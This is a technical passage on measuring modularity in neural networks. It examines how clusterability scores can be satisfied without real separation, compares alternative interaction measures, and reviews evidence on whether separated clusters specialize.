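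Cloud and colleagues combined routing with a different penalty in a small experiment. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs it, on MNIST digits. The code had 32 numbers, and they routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half and 5 to 9 to the other. An encoder trained on only five of the digits can normally encode the others well too, so they added an L1 penalty on the code to make the halves specialize. A separate decoder given only the half for 5 to 9 could then reconstruct those digits, but produced nearly the same picture for all the others. The penalty acts on activations, as MODA's compactness does, and not on the weights between regions.

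A penalty on cross weights would probably not reduce leakage. In the two-weight model, the leaked skill is in $r$, inside the part that stays, so weakening the connections to $f$ would not remove it. The penalty could even increase leakage by causing the core to learn virology itself when it can no longer use the module's output.

It could also deprive the modules of knowledge they need from the core. A virology module trained on 40 million tokens of text depends on the core for grammar and general knowledge. DEMix has no shared core, and Roland and colleagues found that it performed poorly when some subjects had much less data than others, because each module had to learn basic language again. A suitable penalty would therefore weaken only the connections from the module back into the core. The usual scores cannot distinguish these from connections in the other direction, because the weight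 graph is undirected.

The penalty would most plausibly help by reducing the damage from deleting a module, which was severe in the virology experiment before the repair. But training the core with the modules switched off already addresses this. Researchers could test whether the penalty adds anything by training GRAM with and without it until the core reaches the same loss on general text, then comparing the loss on removed subjects and the number of steps needed to relearn them.

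## How a network can score well without being separated

A penalty on the n-cut or on $C$ rewards any change to the weights that improves the score, even if the clusters still depend on each other as much as before. Earlier sections described two such loopholes, soft memberships that all become equal and rotations of a transformer's residual stream. Several others can affect even a simple perceptron with fixed clusters. Researchers have observed two of these in trained networks, where small groups of neurons break off or weights become very uneven in size. The rest follow from the formulas, and no one seems to have measured how often they occur.

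### Tiny disconnected groups

Splitting off two neurons can lower the n-cut, although splitting off a single neuron does not. Suppose two neurons share an edge of strength 0.01, and their edges to the rest of the network add up to 0.0001. The pair has a volume of 0.0201 and adds only 0.005 to the n-cut, as little as a large, well-separated cluster would.

Each such group lowers the total by about 1. If $j$ of the $k$ clusters are detached groups, and the others divide a thoroughly mixed network into equal parts, the n-cut is about

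$$(k-j)\left(1 - \frac{1}{k-j}\right) = k - j - 1 .$$

With 12 clusters, three detached groups lower the score from 11 to 8. Eleven detached groups lower it to 0, although nearly all of the network is still in one piece.

Filan and colleagues think this happened in the L2-regularized perceptrons they retrained, but they do not report how many there were. Retraining catches only the extreme cases. Their small convolutional networks trained on MNIST with L2 had an average n-cut of 8.05 before pruning, compared with 10.69 without regularization, and all five scored better than all of their shuffled copies. These results are consistent with real separation, but three detached groups would give nearly the same n-cut. After pruning, the n-cut rose to 10.75. Pruning may have removed the weak groups, since the graph leaves out neurons that have no connections, but this is only a guess because the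 published results do not include cluster sizes.

Comparing a network with shuffled copies does not rule out this loophole, because shuffling moves strong weights onto the weak neurons and reconnects those neurons to the rest of the network, which gives the copies higher n-cuts than the original. It is better to report the volume of every cluster and recompute the n-cut without the tiny clusters.

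Even when each cluster has a fixed number of neurons, a cluster's weights can all become zero. If only one of four diagonal blocks has any nonzero weights, $C$ is 1, but the layer has only one working part. This did not happen in the CIFAR-10 network of Golechha and colleagues, where one cluster could recognize ships on its own and another could recognize trucks.

### Rescaling neurons

Multiplying the input of a ReLU neuron by a positive number $a$ multiplies its output by $a$. So if we multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by $a$ and divide its outgoing weights by $a$, the network computes the same function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) gives the rule for whole layers, and *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) applies it to each neuron separately in any ReLU network without loops.

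Rescaling does change the weight graph. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Each hidden neuron receives both inputs with weights of 0.5 and sends its output to one output neuron with a weight of 1. Both outputs are always the same mixture of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so nothing is separated. If one cluster contains $x_1$, the first hidden neuron and $y_1$, and the other contains the rest, the n-cut is 0.5. Rescaling both hidden neurons with $a = 0.1$ lowers it to 0.01, because the weights into the hidden neurons, which include every connection between the clusters, shrink and the weights out of them grow.

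Filan and colleagues expected their eigenvalue penalty to cause such rescaling, which would not make a network "more modular in any real sense". They therefore normalize the network after every training step. For each hidden neuron, they combine the incoming weights and the bias into one vector and calculate its length $\ell$. They multiply this vector by $\sqrt{2}/\ell$, which gives it a length of $\sqrt{2}$, and multiply the outgoing weights by $\ell/\sqrt{2}$ to compensate. The value $\sqrt{2}$ preserves the benefits of He initialization, a standard way to choose the starting weights of ReLU networks. They do not report a run without normalization, so they have not shown that the penalty causes the rescaling.

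The table shows the example under different scalings. All five networks compute the same outputs when the inputs are not negative, as with pixel brightness.

| Version | Each weight into a hidden neuron | Each weight out of a hidden neuron | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Rescaled with $a = 0.1$ | 0.05 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Incoming vector of length √2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Outgoing vector of length √2 | 0.35 | 1.41 | 0.33 |
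| Incoming vector of length √2, with a large bias | 0.1 | 5 | 0.04 |

The normalization gives the first two networks the same n-cut of 0.80, so rescaling no longer improves the score. But the value depends on which weights are normalized, since normalizing the outgoing weights instead would give 0.33.

The last row shows a remaining loophole. Each hidden neuron has a bias of about 1.41, which takes up nearly all the permitted length and leaves the incoming weights small. The output neurons subtract the resulting constant with their own biases. The graph does not include biases, so the n-cut falls to 0.04 even though the network satisfies the normalization. The method also does not limit the weights into the output layer, so these weights can grow and make the network more confident in its answers.

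$C$ stays the same if every neuron in a layer is rescaled by the same factor, but it can change if the factors differ. Suppose one neuron has a single incoming weight of 1 from its own cluster, and another has a weight of 1 from each of two clusters. $C$ is then 2/3. Multiplying the first neuron's weight by 10 raises $C$ to 101/102, about 0.99, even though the second neuron still has equal weights from both clusters. GPT-2 doesn't use ReLU, so the rule does not hold exactly for its neurons. However, the learned scale factors in its normalization layers can be rescaled in a similar way if the weights that follow them are changed to compensate.

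### Inflating a few weights

A neuron that never fires makes $C$ even easier to raise. If a layer has a total squared weight of 4 inside clusters and 4 between them, $C$ is 0.5. Adding a weight of 20 inside a cluster, on a connection out of a neuron that never fires, raises $C$ to 404/408, or 0.99, without changing the network's outputs.

The n-cut is less vulnerable because it has a separate term for each cluster. If the eight original weights all have size 1 and form two equal clusters, the n-cut is 1. The added weight lowers its own cluster's term from 0.5 to 0.08 but leaves the other at 0.5, so the n-cut falls to 0.58.

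Training is unlikely to produce a single weight this large. Golechha and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, at which their optimizer moves a weight by roughly 0.001 per step. Reaching 20 would take about 20,000 steps, or 26 passes through CIFAR-10. But sixteen weights of size 5 have the same sum of squares and could grow in a quarter of the time. The task loss wouldn't limit this growth, because the weights have no effect on the outputs. The papers on the clusterability loss don't report weight sizes, which would show whether this growth happened.

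The full distribution of $C$ over shuffled copies reveals this loophole. With two equal clusters, the large weight lands inside a cluster in about half of the copies, and those copies also have a $C$ near 0.99. The average over all copies is still about 0.5, so comparing the network only with that average, or with $1/k$, would miss the problem.

Filan and colleagues observed uneven weights producing low n-cuts. Pruned VGG networks had an average n-cut of 4.70 when trained with L1 regularization and 8.13 without it. But shuffled copies of the regularized networks averaged 0.74, so the arrangement of the weights was far worse than random.

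### Small weights that carry large signals

A neuron's contribution to another neuron is its activation multiplied by the weight between them. In the 2×2 example from the first section, $y_1 = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$, and the scores suggest good separation, with an n-cut of 0.2 and a $C$ of 0.988. If the inputs vary independently, $x_1$ has a variance of 1, and $x_2$ has 20 times the standard deviation of $x_1$, then $x_1$ contributes 0.81 to the variance of $y_1$ and $x_2$ contributes 0.01 × 400 = 4. The other cluster's input, $x_2$, therefore accounts for 83 per cent of the variance of $y_1$, although it has only a tenth of the weight.

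A penalty could shrink the weights between clusters while the task loss enlarges the activations those weights multiply. The network could then score well even though its clusters still influence each other strongly. Normalizing each neuron's incoming weights only partly prevents this, because neurons with equally long weight vectors can still have very different activations. There are no published activation sizes for the clustered networks, so it is unclear how much this affects their scores.

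A network can also look more separated than it is when its activations are redundant. Bushnaq and colleagues show that if one neuron's activation is always a fixed combination of others in its layer, the weights to the next layer can change without affecting the outputs on the training data. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal in every training example, $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ can be replaced by $x_1$. If the weight on $x_2$ crosses between clusters, training could remove it this way, but the network would then behave differently on new data where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ.

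### Unpenalized routes

Mixing can also move to a part of the network that the penalty does not cover. Take two layers of weights with ReLU neurons between them and inputs that are never negative, and let

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the first matrix is $M$ and the second is the identity, the first has a $C$ of 0.69. Swapping the two matrices gives the same outputs, because the hidden neurons are never switched off, but now the first matrix has a $C$ of 1. A penalty on the first matrix alone would be fully satisfied, even though the network would be as mixed as before.

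Bushnaq and colleagues describe the general case. When a group of neurons always switches on and off together, part of the mixing can move from the weights before the group to the weights after it. Rescaling is the special case where the group has one neuron.

The clustered language models had many such routes, including all of their attention heads, but it is unknown whether training moved any mixing there. Penalizing both matrices with matching clusters would close the route in the example but not the routes through attention.

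One can test for leftover routes without listing them by running the network on two inputs, then repeating the first run with one cluster's activations replaced by those from the second. If the clusters are separate, the other clusters' later activations should hardly change.

### Measuring signals instead of weights

Better measures of interaction exist, but none has become standard. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) write in *Clustering units in neural networks* that defining and quantifying modularity is an open problem.

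The simplest correction is to include activations. The penalty in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* multiplies each squared weight by the squared activation of the neuron it comes from:

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^2\, a_j^2 .$$

The penalty uses the product of a neuron's activation and its outgoing weights. Rescaling the neuron changes these by inverse factors, so the product stays the same. Weights from an inactive neuron add nothing to the penalty. Gradient descent can optimize the penalty directly, and this produced modular connections in small networks. Ordinary activation penalties can switch neurons off permanently, but this one hardly penalizes a neuron whose outgoing weights are near zero, so the neuron can become active again.

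The penalty discourages signals within clusters as well as between them. Using the same products in $C$ would target the clusters, but the total can still mislead. In the example where $x_2$ varies 20 times as much as $x_1$, the activation-weighted $C$ is 0.988 because the signal from $x_2$ to $y_2$ dominates it. Yet when the share is calculated separately for each receiving neuron, only 17 per cent of the squared signal into $y_1$ comes from its own cluster.

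Gradients can measure influence in layers where it is not a simple product. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, first replace neurons with directions in activation space, leaving out directions that hardly vary or do not affect the next layer. They then estimate the influence of direction $j$ on direction $i$ in the next layer by integrated gradients:

$$A_{ij}(x) = f_j(x) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{z = t f(x)} dt ,$$

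where $f(x)$ contains the activations for input $x$ and $F$ computes the next layer from them. The formula averages the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual values, then multiplies it by the activation. Each edge is the root mean square of these values over the data, so positive and negative influences do not cancel. To check that small edges are unimportant, the researchers remove as many as they can, smallest first, without losing accuracy.

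In a CIFAR-10 network, the interactions were sparser than with a standard choice of directions, but in GPT-2 small and another language model they remained fairly dense. The researchers used these interactions only to analyse trained networks. With fixed clusters, training could in principle penalise the interactions, but this would require gradients of gradients, which take a lot of computation.

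Soligo and colleagues compare two sets of clusters, one based on weights and one based on correlations between activations. Their "correlation alignment" score is 1 if the two sets are identical and about 0 if they agree no better than chance. The score can reveal weight-based clusters that do not match the network's activity, although they found it less reliable in densely connected networks. Gradient descent cannot optimize the score because it depends on discrete cluster assignments.

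Information theory offers a more general definition. The mutual information between two clusters' activations $b$ and $c$ is

$$I(B;C) = \sum_{b,c} P(b,c) \log_2 \frac{P(b,c)}{P(b)P(c)} ,$$

the number of bits that one reveals about the other. This is not the same as the information they exchange. Two clusters that each copy the same input share all their information without any connection between them. The reverse can happen too. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent coin flips and $y$ is 1 when they differ, $y$ shares no information with $x_1$, yet flipping $x_1$ always changes $y$.

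Setting a cluster's activations by hand distinguishes influence from a common cause. But in the coin example, an experimenter who set $x_1$ and averaged over $x_2$ would still measure zero information, and would have to hold $x_2$ fixed to see the effect.

Golechha and colleagues rejected measures based on conditional entropy because gradient descent cannot optimize them. That objection does not apply to every information-theoretic measure, since *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) trains recurrent networks to reduce mutual information. It also calculates $Q$ separately for the weights and for the correlations between activations, rather than treating them as equivalent.

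A different proposal comes from the study of degenerate networks, whose parameters can change in many ways without affecting the outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that separate modules allow more such changes, because each can vary without disturbing the others. A connection of strength $w$ between modules removes some of this freedom, in proportion to

$$1 - \frac{2 \log w}{\log \varepsilon}, \qquad \sqrt{\varepsilon} \le w \le 1 ,$$

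where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in the loss that one is willing to ignore. Weaker connections count as zero. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a connection of 0.1 counts half as much as a connection of 1, whereas its squared weight is only a hundredth as large. Many weak connections therefore weigh much more heavily than they do in $C$.

The researchers suggest searching for the division that minimizes the sum of these logarithms. Their argument is heuristic because it assumes that the connections constrain the network independently, and there is no settled way to choose $\varepsilon$. Nobody appears to have trained a network on this measure, but it is possible to train with logarithms. Soligo and colleagues do so with a penalty that grows with the logarithm of each weight's size multiplied by the connection's length.

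### Checks for a claim of separation

Before anyone asks what the clusters do, a claim that they are separate should pass these checks:

1. Every cluster has a substantial share of the edge weight, and the score survives the removal of silent neurons and nearly detached groups.
2. The network scores better than almost all of its shuffled copies, and not just better than their average.
3. The score stays good whether one normalizes the incoming or the outgoing weights of hidden neurons.
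4. Most of the signal into each neuron, measured with activations, comes from its own cluster.
5. The same clusters hold across all layers, and the score covers every connection between them, including attention.
6. Replacing one cluster's activations hardly changes the later activations of the others, and changes them much less than in an ordinary network divided in the same way.

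## Whether separated clusters specialize

A network could pass all of these checks while every cluster did the same job. Gradient descent trains all the clusters on the same examples to reduce the same error, so nothing pushes them to specialize. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a mathematical study of linear networks, similarly argues that building modules into an architecture does not guarantee that they specialize.

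### How clusters come to duplicate each other

Take two clusters that read the same input $x$ and add their outputs together. Each has one linear hidden neuron with an incoming weight $u_i$ and an outgoing weight $v_i$, and the correct output is $x$. The network computes $(u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2)\,x$, and gradient descent in small steps gives

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = g\, v_i, \qquad \frac{dv_i}{dt} = g\, u_i ,$$

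where $g$ depends only on the remaining error and is the same for both clusters. If $u_i = v_i$ at the start, both clusters grow at the same relative rate until their contributions add up to 1. Two clusters that start out equal each end up with half of the work. If one starts with weights three times as large as the other's, it ends up with 90 per cent, because its contribution is the product of two weights.

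In a larger network, different clusters could by chance start out better at detecting different features, and then specialize in them. The features grouped in one cluster, such as fur and wheels, might not match any category that people use.

Duplication can also be useful. Averaging four estimates with independent errors of equal size halves the typical error, which is why engineers often combine several networks into an ensemble. A network that sums the outputs of separate clusters can reduce error in the same way.

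### What counts as specialization

Together, the tests for necessity and sufficiency, which remove a cluster or keep only that cluster, can give four results:

| Function without the cluster | Function with only the cluster | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Works | The cluster performs the function |
| Works | Works | Another part of the network duplicates it |
| Fails | Fails | The cluster does part of the work |
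| Works | Fails | The function lies elsewhere, or several parts can stand in for each other |

Duplicate clusters belong in the second row. If two clusters each contribute half of every class score, removing one halves all the scores, so the same class still scores highest.

The effect of disabling a cluster must also be selective, since a cluster that every task needs has not specialized in any of them. Meng and colleagues measure this with a "selective lesion score", which is high if disabling a module harms one subject more than the others. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one task but spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse.

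Almost any large ablation harms some classes more than others, so a cluster counts as specialized only if ablating it has a different effect from ablating a random group of the same size in the same layer.

### Clusters against random groups of neurons

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) made this comparison for image classifiers trained without a clusterability penalty. They used spectral clustering to find clusters, divided each cluster by layer, and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

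Their three most informative measures test each group of neurons separately. The first is the loss in accuracy when the group is switched off, and the second is the difference in that loss between the most and least affected classes. The third is how strongly the whole group responds to an image created by gradient descent to excite it as much as possible. If a single image can strongly excite the whole group, its neurons probably respond to related features.

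To combine the results, they ranked each cluster among its random groups, converted the rank to a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and averaged $-\log p$ over all clusters. The average expected by chance is 0.98, and it would be about 3.7 if every cluster beat all 19 random groups. The table shows the averages for clusters found from the weights of the whole network.

| Network and data | Loss in accuracy | Difference between classes | Response to one image |
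|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 0.49 | 1.72 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.13 | |

More clusters than expected were important to the network, and neurons in the same cluster tended to respond to the same images. But the clusters were rarely specific to particular classes. In VGG-16, removing a cluster affected the classes more evenly than removing a random group of neurons did.

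Hod and colleagues also calculated an average effect, and by that measure a typical cluster often appeared to matter less than a random group. The measure is biased downwards, so the ranks are better evidence. It is the mean of $2x/(x+\mu)$ over clusters, where $x$ is the damage from removing a cluster and $\mu$ is the average damage from removing a random group. If removing half the clusters does no damage and removing each of the others does $2\mu$, the average damage is exactly $\mu$, but the measure gives 0.67 instead of 1.

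In the image test, neurons in a cluster may respond to the same images partly because of how the algorithm forms clusters. It often groups neurons in the same layer because they have strong connections to the same neurons in the layer before, so an image that activates those earlier neurons will affect the whole group. That part of the shared response would appear even if the neurons did nothing useful together.

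### Two modules with few connections between them

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built the separation into the network and varied it. Two recurrent modules of 25 neurons each received a different MNIST digit. The network had to report one of the digits, depending on whether the two had the same parity. The modules could solve this task by each recognizing its own digit and sending the other a single bit.

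If a fraction $p$ of the possible connections between the modules exists, the graph modularity is

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)} ,$$

with a maximum of 0.5. To measure specialization, Béna and Goodman trained a separate network to read each digit from one module's activity. They rescaled its accuracy so that guessing scored 0 and perfect accuracy scored 1, then subtracted the score for one digit from the score for the other. If the reader identified a module's own digit 95 per cent of the time and the other digit 50 per cent of the time, the specialization would be 0.94 − 0.44 = 0.5. They also measured the effect of removing a module, and how similar its activity was for inputs that shared a digit.

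All three measures showed only weak specialization even when $Q$ was above 0.4, and rose sharply only when $Q$ was near its maximum. This is partly because a $Q$ of 0.4 still leaves about 69 of the 625 possible connections between the clusters in each direction, although the task requires only one bit of communication. $Q$ is 0.48 with 10 connections and 0.498 with one, so nearly all the variation in connectivity that matters occurs close to the maximum.

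Signals also cross between modules repeatedly. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) suggests that separated structure leads to separated function only if paths of several steps also stay inside the modules. At $Q = 0.4$, a tenth of the connections cross. If a path crosses with probability $c$ at each step, the probability that it ends in the module where it began is

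$$\frac{1 + (1-2c)^t}{2}$$

after $t$ steps. For $c = 0.1$ and five steps, this is 0.66, so a third of the paths end in the other module.

Other conditions mattered as much as the connections. Specialization was weaker when the two digits were often equal, and much weaker when both modules saw both digits. In that case, module size had the most influence, and the modules specialized once they were too small for either to recognize both digits alone.

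The clusters in Golechha and colleagues' image classifiers also share their inputs, so we would expect little specialization there based on these results, especially if each cluster has enough neurons to recognize several classes. This prediction is an extrapolation to larger networks, because Béna and Goodman's networks were tiny and had only two modules.

The measures can also miss a division of labour. When each module had its own output and the network used the more confident of the two, one module often produced all the final answers while the other supplied context. The module producing the answers needed information about both digits, so it counted as less specialized, although the two modules were clearly doing different things.

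### Learning addition twice

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for separate functions among individual weights. They trained a network, froze its weights, and trained a mask that kept or removed each weight. The mask's loss favoured removing a weight unless a chosen function needed it. The remaining weights were enough for that function, and removing them from the full network showed whether the function also needed them.

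A feedforward network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, each had to add two pairs of numbers modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. Each network could have learned addition once and used it for both pairs. The feedforward network processed one pair at a time so that the two calculations could not interfere, while the LSTM received both pairs together. The table shows each network's accuracy on each pair under different masks.

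| Weights kept | Feedforward, first pair | Feedforward, second pair | LSTM, first pair | LSTM, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those needed for the first pair | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except those | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

An accuracy of 1 per cent is what guessing would give. Each network had learned addition twice, in almost entirely separate weights.

These two sets of weights pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency almost perfectly, and they are selective. Yet both do the same computation, only on different inputs. If removing one set made the network fail at the first sum but not the second, that would look like strong evidence of specialization, but it would be so only if "adding the first pair" counts as a function of its own.

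A network trained to add or multiply the same inputs partly separated the two operations. The masks for addition and multiplication overlapped less in the hidden layers than in the input and output layers. Part of the difference came from multiplication needing 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Csordás and colleagues conclude that how much two operations share weights depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

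They also found weights in CIFAR-10 classifiers that were needed for only one class. They trained a mask on the other nine classes, and the weights it removed mattered mainly for the missing class. Without the weights specific to aeroplanes, the network misclassified many aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. This is compatible with Hod and colleagues' results, because a neuron can contribute to several classes through different weights, and removing the whole neuron would affect them all.

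In both lines of work, networks duplicated less when capacity was scarce. When Béna and Goodman made their modules small, the modules stopped learning both digits. When Csordás and colleagues trained one network on a series of MNIST tasks with differently scrambled pixels, it reused few weights until it had almost run out of free ones. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) likewise reports that compact task-specific parts can emerge under a sparsity constraint, alongside computation that the tasks share.

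### Whether separable tasks separate the weights

If separation and specialization go together, a task made of independent parts should produce a more clusterable network. Filan and colleagues tested this with two small pictures placed side by side. In the control task, both pictures showed the same class, which the network had to name. In the other task, the classes were random and the network had to add their numbers modulo 10, so it would help to process each picture independently before combining the results.

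The table adds two tasks. In one, a network received two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and computed 512 polynomials built from the same few terms, such as $x^2 y$. In the other, a network had to memorize 3,000 images of noise, as in the first section. All values are for pruned perceptrons with 12 clusters.

| Task | N-cut | N-cut of shuffled copies | Difference | Runs below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
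| MNIST pairs, same class | 8.92 | 9.04 | 0.11 | 3 of 5 |
| MNIST pairs, sum of classes | 8.46 | 9.18 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST pairs, same class | 8.45 | 8.80 | 0.35 | 4 of 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST pairs, sum of classes | 8.64 | 9.05 | 0.41 | 5 of 5 |
| Polynomials | 8.01 | 9.30 | 1.29 | 5 of 5 |
| Memorized noise | 8.75 | 9.15 | 0.41 | 10 of 10 |

The MNIST results fit the prediction. But on Fashion-MNIST, the difference from shuffled copies barely depended on the task, and the n-cut was higher for the separable task. The memorizing networks are an even greater problem for the idea, because their data had no separable parts, yet their n-cuts were as far below those of their shuffled copies as in the networks that added Fashion-MNIST classes.

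Even the MNIST networks that added classes were far from splitting in two. Their n-cut of 8.46 means about 70 per cent of a typical cluster's edge weight went to other clusters. Filan and colleagues do not report whether any clusters corresponded to the left and right pictures, though that would be more direct evidence of specialization than the n-cut.

In small convolutional networks, which received the two pictures as separate channels, the separable task lowered the n-cut by only 0.12 on MNIST after pruning. None of those networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies.

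Filan and colleagues also mixed MNIST with LINES, a dataset in which the label is the number of vertical lines in the picture. They expected different regions of the network to handle the two kinds of picture, which would give a lower n-cut than training on either dataset alone. Instead, the n-cuts for both mixtures fell between those for MNIST alone (8.88) and LINES alone (7.36). The n-cut was 7.96 when both datasets supplied every class, and 8.26 when LINES supplied the classes 0 to 4 and MNIST the rest.

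Both mixtures have n-cuts close to 8.12, the average of the two single datasets. Splitting a thoroughly mixed network into two equal halves would lower its n-cut by about 1, from 11 to 10, and neither mixture shows signs of a drop that large. Filan and colleagues caution that LINES is very artificial, so the result may not apply to other mixtures.

Later work on function also has mixed results. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which convolutional networks trained on faces and objects developed a separate subnetwork for each. But in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization*, recurrent networks that had to remember two independent things did not separate them unless a penalty reduced the information shared by two groups of neurons. With the penalty, the groups took on different functions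 before their connections separated. If this order is typical, a penalty on weights acts on the step that normally comes second.

### Separating weights or separating use

Golechha and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on clusters separated by a penalty. They found no added specialization in image classifiers or language models. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) independently tested the clusterability loss on a larger classifier, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. They report that the clusters did not take on meaningful roles and that the loss reduced accuracy.

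One method makes blocks of neurons compete instead of constraining the weights. For each image, only the block with the strongest activations stays active. One loss term encourages one block to be clearly strongest for each image, and another encourages equal use of all blocks. Neither term uses class labels. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's, and classes from the same broad category shared a block about three times as often as expected by chance.

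The comparison somewhat favours their method because they measure specialization by how well an image's class predicts which block responds most strongly. If one cluster always had the largest activations, this measure would be zero even if the other clusters did different things. The result still shows that blocks can specialize without weak connections between them, as they do when training uses labels to route examples.

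Rossigneux and Haroun also trained a version in which all blocks stayed on. Its blocks developed different class preferences but could not work alone, because each relied on the others. A block's preference for a class is therefore weaker evidence of specialization than its ability to recognize that class alone.

### The wrong tasks or the wrong parts

The null results may reflect tests for the wrong functions. Most tests on image classifiers compare accuracy by class, and a cluster for fur might look unspecialized in them because it would help with cats, dogs and horses alike. Hod and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their clusters responded to common image features rather than particular classes. However, Golechha and colleagues tested chemistry questions at two levels of detail and found no added specialization at either.

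Groups of neurons may also be the wrong parts to test for specialization. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and looked for a double dissociation between two that have little in common: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. They first removed groups of neurons, then groups of directions in activation space. Each direction can involve every neuron. The table gives their double dissociation score, where 0 means none, for networks with two different activation functions.

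| What they removed | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons, chosen by their activity in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Directions at right angles | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions at other angles allowed | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, a search for better groups of neurons raised the score only to 0.08. The two tasks relied on different parts of the activation space, but no way of grouping the neurons would have revealed this.

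Saha and colleagues report similar separations between content and style in vision models, and between grammar and meaning in language models. In these models, they tested whether each group of directions could retrieve similar inputs. This test shows where the information is, but not whether the model uses it separately.

Given these results, it is risky to conclude that a network has no functional parts because a test on its neurons failed. But the results do not support the claim that separating the weight graph creates such parts. A penalty on weights between neurons cannot reward a separation that exists only between directions, and the clusters are not functional parts if the network's functions are spread over all of them.

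The reply also needs limits, because someone can always propose another function after a test fails. Researchers could name features such as fur and wheels in advance and use the masks of Csordás and colleagues to find the weights each feature depends on. They could then check whether those weights fall in different clusters more often in a penalized network than in one trained without the penalty and divided into the same blocks.
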